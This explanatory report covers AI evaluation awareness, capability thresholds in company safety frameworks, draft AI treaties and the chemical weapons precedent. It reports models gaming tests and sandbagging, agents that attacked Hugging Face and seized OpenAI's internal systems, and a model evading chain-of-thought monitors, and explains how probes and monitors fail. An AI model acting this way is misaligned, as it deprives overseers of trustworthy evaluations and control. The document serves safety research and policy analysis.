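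Test results can be too high or too low when a model knows it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, point out that a model may deliberately do badly on a test of ability, or use its knowledge of the test to cheat. In a test of behaviour, it may act well because it expects someone to check, or act badly because it assumes a simulation has no real consequences. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 knew they were taking a test, which led them to look for information about the scorer.

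Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau note in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) that an outside organisation declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model had remarked on being tested so often that the organisation considered its own results unreliable.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. Suppose that it misbehaves at a rate *r* in real use, that it recognises a share *a* of its tests, and that in those it cuts its misbehaviour by a fraction *s*. If the tests otherwise resemble real use, evaluators will observe

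measured rate = *r* × (1 − *a* × *s*).

Suppose a model's true rate of misbehaviour is 10% and it recognises 80% of its tests. Evaluators will measure a rate of 10% if recognition changes nothing, 6% if it halves the misbehaviour, and 2% if it stops the misbehaviour.

Most published figures are attempts to estimate *a*. To correct a test result, evaluators also need *s*, which is harder to find because they would have to observe the same model in comparable situations that it believed were real.

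### How researchers measure recognition

The simplest way to find out whether models recognise a test is to ask them. Li and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected 746 transcripts of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed the transcripts to 12 models and asked each model up to five questions per transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed meant for a practical purpose or for assessment. A transcript's rating is the share of answers that indicate a test.

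The researchers measure a model's skill as the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test above a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 among Anthropic's models, from 0.78 to 0.83 among OpenAI's and from 0.76 to 0.87 among Google's.

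Small differences between models' scores are less meaningful than they appear. Every model tended to rate transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, and the writer's identity accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings. Using a fixed set of questions could also understate a model's score by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues developed corrections for both problems, but the scores above include only the second correction.

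The researchers regard their results as an upper limit on what a model would recognise without being asked. That holds only if the model answers honestly, which they did not test. Asking also doesn't show whether the model was thinking about tests while it worked.

To tell whether a model recognises that it is being tested, evaluators usually search its written reasoning for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Li and colleagues cite a similar rise in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 20% to 80% over its training. They also cite later work that found that, after training meant only to improve its abilities, OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it would be graded.

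Two studies of Olmo 3, an open model family, suggest at which stage of training models start to remark more often that they are being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) compared saved versions of the 32-billion-parameter model. The rate was similar after the first two stages of post-training and much higher after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind reasoning models. Heidari and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern. On an honesty test, the share of the model's responses with any hint of awareness rose from 0.9% before post-training to 3.8% after the second stage and 6.1% in the final reasoning version. The 7-billion-parameter model showed no such rise at the last stage. If the pattern holds for larger models, the training that improves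 the abilities developers want to measure also increases evaluation awareness.

### Why the count of remarks is unreliable

A model that rarely mentions being tested may still recognise tests. The clearest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Anthropic models, as Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) report in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. When the institute asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of test settings and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the rate at which the models raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so an evaluator who counted only those remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

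The figures for later models are just as hard to compare. In June 2026, Anthropic reported significantly more stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models. It described the awareness of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". According to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic found more stated awareness in Opus 4.8 than in Mythos Preview, but one of its auditing tools indicated the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the tool was wrong.

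At the other extreme, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models showed awareness of being tested in fewer than 5% of responses in every condition. The paper studies how models respond to hints about a user's preferences, which are less conspicuous than a staged chance to commit sabotage. The rate of awareness therefore depends on the test as well as the model, much as a capability score depends on the elicitation method.

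To detect when a model recognises a test without saying so, researchers usually use a probe, a simple statistical detector fitted to the numbers that pass through the network. Heidari and colleagues built probes for six open models, and the best probe for each one distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. But on individual prompts, the probe's reading correlated only weakly with whether the model mentioned a test (0.19 at most), and for most of the models a probe pointing in a random direction correlated about as well.

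To check such detectors against a known answer, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its response whenever it took a prompt for a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. The researchers could then use the sign to identify which prompts the model had taken for tests. In one setup, it appeared in responses to 99.7% of the exam questions in MMLU but only 2.6% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a safety test. When the instructions described the interaction as an evaluation, the StrongREJECT figure rose to 93.9%.

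The researchers then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal activity, using ten probes and two newer families of methods. None consistently beat chance. They consider this an easy case, because the model relied on obvious cues, so the same methods deserve little trust on a model that recognises subtler ones. (A model trained to stay silent may also differ inside from one that has simply stopped mentioning tests.)

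### Experiments on behaviour

Researchers can learn whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by suppressing that recognition. They find a pattern of internal activity that accompanies awareness of being tested, then weaken it while the model works. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gave the model staged opportunities to misbehave. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that misaligned actions became more likely in some cases. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic found a smaller effect in Opus 4.6, where some misaligned behaviour became modestly more common and other behaviour changed little.

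These results seem to show that the models behaved better because they recognised the test. But Feng and colleagues suggest that the pattern researchers weaken may overlap with the parts of the network that make a model refuse harmful requests. Weakening it would then reduce refusals directly, whether or not the model recognised the test.

They tested this on an open reasoning model, QwQ-32B, in three steps:

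1. They compared the model's neurons while it was writing that it was in a test and while it was writing the rest of the same reasoning. They then ranked the neurons by how much their activity differed.
2. They held the top-ranked neurons at their ordinary average activity. With 5,000 neurons fixed in this way, the rate of stated awareness, which had been between 12.6% and 51.8% depending on the model and test, fell to 1.4% or less. Fixing randomly chosen neurons had little effect. QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests.
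3. They repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the neurons' output that promotes refusal. Stated awareness stayed low, and about half of the lost refusals came back.

Refusals fell even in responses where the model would not have mentioned a test. Feng and colleagues calculate that written remarks about being tested explain only 4–10% of the fall, so counting them is a poor way to estimate how much awareness has inflated a safety score. About half of the effect came from the overlap they had suspected, so earlier experiments of this kind may have overestimated the influence of awareness.

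The study doesn't show that recognising a test is harmless. Fixing the neurons also lowered a probe's reading of unspoken awareness, and a drop in that awareness could explain part of the fall in refusals. The refusal analysis covers only one model and one kind of behaviour, and a model's willingness to refuse a request is weak evidence of whether it would hide an ability.

Other studies found effects of different sizes. Donnelly and colleagues cite one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about evaluation changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which the same kind of edit had at most a small effect on the answers of open models. In a third, the direction of the effect varied between models. An evaluator therefore cannot apply one model's *s* to another.

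### Astra's test results and its written reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with evidence that it behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI hid a second piece of text in the software surrounding some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, where a model could reach it only by going outside the task. Sol tried to reach it most of the time, and Astra never did.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critic's post, objects that the setting was contrived and that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples when the model was set to reason at length. Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that, given this awareness, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

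OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misaligned behaviour. This result is harder to dismiss than one from a test with a planted temptation, because ordinary work probably looks less like a test. But it was still a simulation, and OpenAI doesn't report in the overview how often Astra recognised it as one.

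Evaluators normally check such results by reading the model's reasoning, but this has become less informative. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could also underperform without being noticed when OpenAI instructed it to. According to the system card, as quoted by Transformer, OpenAI "would likely be unable to catch it" if Astra tried this covertly.

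These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and they don't show that it does so unprompted. OpenAI still takes the trend seriously and wants ways to check a model that don't depend on its written reasoning.

The loss barely affects Astra's Critical rating for hacking, which rests on working exploits. But it weakens any conclusion that Astra fell short of some other threshold, because the model's reasoning is now less useful for judging whether it tried. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects evaluation awareness to increase.

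### Google DeepMind's levels for instrumental reasoning

A company can write a threshold for this kind of property before its models reach it, as Google DeepMind did in February 2025. To address the danger of an AI system deliberately undermining human control, it proposed in version 2.0 of its safety framework to watch for a baseline level of instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out what steps would serve a goal (Google DeepMind, 2025). For a model with the wrong goal, one such step might be getting round the people who supervise it.

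Google DeepMind built tests for two abilities that a model would need to undermine human control. The current version (3.1) of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines situational awareness as the ability to "discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting" and stealth as the ability to "circumvent basic oversight mechanisms". A model reaches the threshold when its instrumental reasoning gives it enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Recognising a test is one part of situational awareness, so the threshold covers it among other abilities.

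At first, reaching a level had few consequences. Version 3.0, from September 2025, called its misalignment levels exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and didn't specify what would make the risk acceptable. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, turned them into a "tracked capability level", a new lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. Once a model reaches it, Google DeepMind must periodically assess the risk from misalignment, including in sensitive internal uses such as automating AI research, and add safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable.

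This case has one of the best results so far on the first two of the four questions. Apollo Research already had tests for scheming, so Google DeepMind was not the first to name the danger, but it included the danger in its rules and has specific tests for it. OpenAI's framework lists the deliberate hiding of abilities only as a subject for research and sets no level for it.

Unlike a threshold for hacking, this threshold measures an ability that can also spoil the measurement. A model with enough stealth and situational awareness could recognise the test and fail it on purpose. A poor result is most trustworthy while models are still too weak to do this. If the abilities grow gradually, evaluators should see some models pass a few of the tests before any model can hide its skill. A sudden jump between two rounds of testing could remove that warning. The framework sets earlier "alert thresholds"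 for its higher tier, but it mentions none for tracked levels.

Google DeepMind makes the remaining judgements itself. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the new tier an improvement but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability. For example, the company may accept the risk from a model at this level if it considers the model very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. Behavioural tests would be an obvious basis for that decision, but evaluation awareness makes them less reliable.

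For models at this level, the framework suggests safeguards such as audits, limits on the model's tools and access, and training it to behave as intended. Its example for sensitive uses inside the company is monitoring the model's written reasoning. That monitoring could be much less effective for a model that controls its reasoning as well as Astra does, and Google DeepMind would then have to rely more on the other safeguards.

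## Draft AI treaties and the precedent of the chemical weapons ban

Google DeepMind decides for itself whether a model has reached one of the company's capability levels, and it can rewrite those levels. A treaty could take both powers away from the company, but it would be harder to correct, because governments need one another's consent to change it.

### What governments have agreed so far

No treaty in force appears to set an AI capability threshold. The closest candidate is the framework convention on AI from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Canada, Israel and Japan among them, but not China. *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* explains that the convention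 takes effect only after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members. The EU ratified it in May 2026.

The convention requires governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. One chapter covers risk management, but the convention sets no capability threshold. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* describes it as technology-neutral, so that it stays relevant as AI changes. New abilities can't make such a text obsolete. The drawback is that no duty takes effect when a new ability appears, so someone must first notice the danger, and each government then decides how to respond. Governments also have some choice over how they deal with private companies. Ukraine, for example, declared that it will take "other appropriate measures" towards them, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

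The talks between the United States and China have produced even less text. At a summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and to open a channel for warnings about AI incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report from November, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, noted after the summit that the governments had not agreed on which incidents would justify using the channel or what information they would share.

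The US and China may eventually set a threshold for warning each other about AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify the other side. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

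A threshold of this kind would depend on what an AI system has done, so it would cover abilities that nobody had listed. But the warning would come after the event, perhaps long after. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to establish that its own agents were responsible, so no government could have learned that from the company sooner.

### A draft that limits training and research

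The most detailed proposal for a stricter treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers fear that a superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards such a system, possibly for decades. They admit that governments don't yet have the political will for this.

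They would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do. They chose training compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft sets three limits:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^22 operations | The developer must report the run in advance and get approval |
| Above 10^23 operations of post-training, including any further training of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |
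| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues' highest compute limit is a tenth of the amount at which the EU's AI Act adds duties. It is also below what some models had already used, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. They set the limit low because they don't know at what scale models become dangerous, and because better methods will make future models more capable for the same compute.

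The draft also requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to be in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so a developer could not easily train a large model in secret.

To get approval for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer must open its code and data to the treaty's technical body, obtain written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and use only training methods from an approved list. This list is the draft's best protection against surprises because it forbids any method that the technical body hasn't approved, whereas company policies name certain dangers and leave everything else to the company's judgement.

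The approved list could have delayed reasoning models. If the treaty had been in force before OpenAI developed o1, a developer could have raised the post-training of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 from 1% of its pre-training compute to 3% without exceeding the post-training limit, since the extra training would take about 6 × 10^22 operations. But the new reinforcement learning methods would probably not have been on the list, so the developer would have had to wait for permission to use them. The same requirement would delay harmless improvements.

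A fixed compute limit also weakens with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. To hold ability constant, the highest limit would have to fall at the same rate:

limit after *t* years = 10^24 / 3^*t*.

After a little over four years it would reach 10^22, below which the draft requires no approval. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

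The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. A research division would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. To check compliance, governments could interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The restrictions would be hard to enforce because a few people with ordinary computers might be able to develop a different approach to AI.

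### If a model surprised the inspectors

Under MIRI's draft, the response to a dangerous property that the text doesn't mention would depend on where the property appeared:

| Where it appears | Who can act | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| In an approved training run | The technical body can pause that run, or every run of the same class | At once |
| In a run too small to need approval | The head of the technical body can lower the limits | At once, but only for 30 days |
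| In a suspected secret project | The United States and China can jointly order an inspection | Access within 24 hours of the order |

The power to pause a run applies to any "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", so inspectors don't need to have named the property beforehand. They still have to notice it, which could be harder if the model can detect when it is being tested.

The head of the technical body could make emergency changes to the compute limits, the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research. Each change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, each with a veto, so a change would lapse if either objected. They could easily disagree, since a tighter limit may disadvantage one country more than the other. Chris McGuire, a former US National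 Security Council official, said that the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the two countries can achieve given their current relations, according to VOA.

The draft does much less about models that already exist. Its rules on training methods do not cover techniques that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. Users once brought out chain-of-thought reasoning by prompting alone, and the training limits would not apply if someone brought out a dangerous ability in an old model the same way. Scher and colleagues accept this gap because controls on the use of models would be more invasive. They also judged in August 2025 that it was not obvious that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence.

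That judgement is harder to rely on after the events of 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, not during training. If the treaty had been in force earlier, its compute limits would probably have prevented OpenAI from training those models. If it had come into force after they were trained, OpenAI could have kept running them in monitored facilities, where inspectors would mainly have looked for forbidden training.

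### Red lines without a mechanism

Other proposals list things that AI systems must never do, or be used for, and leave enforcement for later. In September 2025, a campaign called the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026, according to its *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). More than 200 prominent people initially signed the call, including ten Nobel laureates. Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines* notes that the call doesn't set specific limits but suggests several, such as bans on designing biological weapons, on mass surveillance and on AI impersonation. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) also lists bans on giving AI command of nuclear arsenals or of lethal autonomous weapons.

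The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, had produced a more specific list in Beijing in March 2024. Under the Beijing statement, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. A system also should not be able to mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things.

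Most of the campaign's examples in the press concern human decisions. A government can refuse to let AI command nuclear weapons without knowing exactly what the latest model can do, and the ban still applies when a more capable model appears. The Beijing list mostly concerns the abilities and conduct of AI systems, so somebody would have to test for them. Its last item covers models that hide their abilities, and the list appeared nearly a year before Google DeepMind proposed levels for the reasoning behind such behaviour.

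Neither text lists unauthorised cooperation among agents. The Beijing statement's line on power-seeking might have covered the agents that took control of OpenAI's internal systems in July 2026, because its wording is broad enough to include methods nobody had described. But the statement gives nobody the authority to decide that a system has crossed a line or to stop that system. It recommends that governments register models above certain compute or capability thresholds but does not specify the thresholds. A property missing from either text would therefore produce no response until governments wrote their own rules.

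### How the chemical weapons ban handled an unlisted poison

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has had to deal with a danger missing from its lists of chemicals. The convention combines two kinds of rule. The first, known as the general-purpose criterion, is a ban defined by purpose. It treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The second consists of three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the convention.

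On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) recounts the legal consequences. The agent was not on any of the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), but using it to harm people already violated the treaty because its ban depended on a chemical's purpose.

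The omission was not a complete surprise, because publications had discussed these agents for years. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered them in 2011 but found no information they could verify, so they had a better reason for the omission than OpenAI had for leaving scheming out of its first framework.

Chemicals on Schedule 1, the strictest of the three schedules, are subject to particularly demanding rules for declaration and inspection, according to Costanzi Research. Before the amendment listed Novichok agents there, a government that studied them for a permitted purpose, such as protecting its soldiers, did not have to declare the work under those rules, and inspectors had no routine way to check it. Alastair Hay, a toxicologist quoted by The Wire, said after the vote that the OPCW "can now keep tabs on these chemicals". The OPCW also added reference data on some of the agents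 to its central database, which helps laboratories identify samples.

Despite the gap, states still had to declare any chemical weapon, whether or not the chemical was listed, because the duty depends on the weapon's purpose. Britain could therefore accuse Russia of failing for years to declare programmes dating from the 1970s, an accusation Russia rejected. But without routine declarations and inspections, other governments had less chance of finding evidence before an attack.

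### Twenty-seven months to change a list

The convention has a simplified procedure for amending its schedules, but its first use was slow. Guatemala raised the possibility of an amendment within a month of the Salisbury attack, and several other governments called for action. They did not realise at first that a member had to submit a formal proposal. In June 2018, a second incident with the same agent killed a person in Britain. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted their proposal that October.

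The OPCW's executive council approved the joint proposal in January 2019, and Russia dissociated itself from the decision. Members then had 90 days to object, and Russia's objection sent the matter to the full conference. In November 2019 the conference adopted both the joint proposal and a revised Russian one. Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia had dropped its opposition once the others accepted its additions. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, after a further 180-day wait.

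The process took 27 months from the first poisoning, longer than the two years between OpenAI's preview of o1 and its release of Astra. The convention also has no explicit rules for what governments must declare after a change to the schedules, so the OPCW (2020) had to work out those duties from existing provisions.

About ten weeks after the amendment took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another agent of the same type. That agent was not on the schedules either, although the amendment had added whole families of chemicals, including some that nobody was known to have made. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, however long and sophisticated, but he still considers the schedules useful for verification.

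The ban by purpose covered the new agent immediately, but enforcement did not follow. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other countries formally asked Russia to answer questions about the Navalny case. Russia sent long documents that did not address their concerns. By the time Kelle wrote, no country had used inspection on demand, the treaty's strongest tool, and he doubted that an inspection would settle who was responsible. A broad ban avoids disputes over whether an act is illegal, but governments must still be willing to respond to violations.

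The OPCW has sometimes adapted much faster without changing the convention's text. The convention doesn't mention terrorists, but its members had set up a working group on terrorism by December 2001, after the September attacks. They could do this because they had a permanent organisation with regular meetings and a broad enough mandate. An AI treaty with the same kind of institution could begin studying a new danger in weeks, even if formally changing its limits took years.

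### Whether AI has a purpose to judge

A rule based on purpose works for chemical weapons partly because inspectors have physical evidence. They can check whether the type and amount of a chemical make sense for medicine, industry or protective research. A general AI model has no single purpose. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber to help defenders find software flaws, but an attacker could exploit the same flaws. The amount of compute used to train a model doesn't show what its developer or users intend.

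A test based on purpose is still useful when someone misuses AI for an end that is already illegal. A government that used a model to invent a new poison for use as a weapon would violate the Chemical Weapons Convention, even if the poison was on no list and no treaty mentioned AI. Lawmakers don't need to anticipate the model's ability, because the law already forbids the result. But the ban does little to help identify a dangerous model before someone uses it.

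Banning AI by its intended purpose works least well when the danger is unintended. OpenAI meant only to test the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a treaty that banned only AI built for unauthorised attacks would not have covered the test. Scher and colleagues raise this problem in discussing an existing ban on laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people, which isn't meant to prevent anyone from making such a weapon by accident. Their own draft bans activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, whatever the developer's aim. It also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove intent.

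A treaty can also define dangerous AI by its effects. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) combines a limit on compute with emergency plans and new communication channels between governments. Its definition of dangerous AI includes any system that poses severe risks to global or national security. This could cover accidents as well as deliberate misuse, and abilities that nobody had listed. But governments would have to agree that the risk was severe, perhaps before any incident had occurred and with a valuable model at stake. Independent laboratories were able to identify the poison used in Salisbury within weeks, but no comparable method exists for showing that a new AI model poses such a risk.

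### Treaties that technology overtakes

Kelle and the MIRI researchers draw different lessons from older arms treaties. Kelle argues that the Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't need amending, because its general wording lets governments change their policies as threats change. He wants them to reaffirm that the treaty bans chemicals according to their purpose, and to make more use of new scientific tools, including ones that can deal with unfamiliar chemicals without a list.

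Scher and colleagues prefer numbers where possible, because numbers prevent disputes over the meaning of words. They cite a 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and forced several navies to scrap large ones. The naval treaty restricted the total tonnage of battleships but not the number of cruisers, so navies competed in building cruisers up to the permitted size until a further treaty limited cruiser numbers in 1930. Developers facing a cap on training compute would have a similar reason to put their effort into whatever the cap left out.

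The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by defining AI broadly. It argues that a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to develop another kind of AI that the definition didn't cover. It concedes that the broad definition may be too wide, since it could include spellcheckers. Even under this definition, if a new kind of AI needed few specialised chips, the treaty's inspectors would have the legal authority to stop its development but could no longer find it by tracking chips.

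## Clauses meant to cover unlisted dangers

The chemical weapons ban covers unlisted poisons because it defines a weapon by its purpose. Company safety frameworks and the EU's code of practice also have clauses meant to cover unlisted dangers. These are mostly instructions for developers to keep looking for other dangers, and they are much vaguer about what a developer must do after finding one.

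### What the clauses require

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025, had three such clauses. The first was the list that named hacking as an ability needing investigation. Anthropic planned to work out a threshold for hacking in a future version, but dropped it from the next one, shortly before the Mythos decision. Anthropic had left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the ability well enough. That was an odd reason, since the list was meant for abilities whose thresholds were still unclear.

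The second clause required Anthropic to repeat its full set of tests when a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold since the last full set, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order the tests at any time.

Effective compute counts better methods as well as more arithmetic. If a developer uses *c* times as much training compute, and better methods make each operation *a* times as productive, then

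growth in effective compute = *c* × *a*.

Doubling both training compute and the efficiency of training methods would be a fourfold gain, which would trigger the tests. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year. At that rate, a developer whose training compute stayed constant would take about 15 months to reach a fourfold gain, so the six-month limit would trigger the tests first.

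The time limit also had to cover improvements like those of OpenAI's o1. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training but had no measure for gains from later techniques, so for those it relied on the number of months elapsed. A model that improved suddenly through a new technique could have gone up to half a year without full testing unless the officer intervened.

Anthropic mostly kept to its testing schedule. Its first policy required a round of tests every three months, and in October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished the latest round three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation such as chain-of-thought prompting. It then doubled the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. Anthropic appears not to have said publicly whether a rise in effective compute alone ever triggered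 a round.

The third clause was the broadest of the three. The full tests measured how far a model was from the listed thresholds, but this clause required Anthropic to make "a compelling case" that it was not overlooking any threat that carried substantial risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the overall case for a model was good enough. The clause included no method for finding an overlooked threat, and a company can easily persuade itself that it has overlooked nothing.

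OpenAI's research categories, which also include autonomous replication, have no levels, so no test result triggers a duty. The company's leaders decide whether to give a danger a threshold. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Requiring the danger to be measurable makes sense for a threshold, but it excludes any new property that nobody can test for yet. OpenAI had not moved any research category onto its list of thresholds by early December 2026.

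The EU's code of practice requires every signatory to assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Each time signatories carry out a full risk assessment, they must also work out whether their model poses any other systemic risk, for instance to public health or fundamental rights, even if nobody has noticed a new ability. The developer makes the initial judgement and reports it to the Commission's AI Office, which can question it. Developers needn't publish these reports in full, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any company has added a risk this way.

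### How twelve frameworks scored

SaferAI, a research organisation, has assessed what companies promise to do about unknown risks. Its study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first appeared in December 2025 and was later revised. The researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped into four equally weighted areas. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it for consistency. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice, 50% if it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if it gives exemplary detail.

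| Area | Median company | Best company | Best practices of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Every company scored between 0% and 10% on finding unknown risks before release. To score well, a company had to commit to a process such as open-ended red-teaming, in which testers explore a model without a fixed list of dangers. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and Nvidia said that it might test for "emerging risks". None described a deliberate search for new kinds of danger. Anthropic also scored no more than 10%, although the version assessed, 2.2, included its promise to show that it had overlooked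 nothing important.

Some companies did better at watching for new risks after release. Meta and Cohere each scored 50% for having a process to identify them, and Meta scored 75% for explaining how it would add a new risk to its assessments. But Meta's process starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end. A model that could complete nine of the ten steps in the earlier example would not trigger it.

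SaferAI set a deliberately demanding standard and judged only what the frameworks promise. A company may look for unknown risks without promising to, as Anthropic did with the open-ended red-teaming it described in 2022, but outsiders can't hold it to a search it never promised. The scores also involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which ranked third overall. But the scores on unknown risks are so uniformly low that small changes in scoring would hardly matter.

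### Anthropic's move to risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) changed how the company responds to capability thresholds. Under earlier versions, a model that reached a threshold had to have specified safeguards, and Anthropic had to restrict the model and further training if it couldn't provide them. The new version keeps a list of thresholds but attaches two responses to each. One is what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and the other is a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

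The policy also requires Anthropic to write a risk report every three to six months. The report must set out the threats Anthropic considered, the evidence about its models and the safeguards in place, then estimate the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Unlike a yes-or-no threshold, the report can describe a danger that is growing or uncertain, or one that comes from several abilities together.

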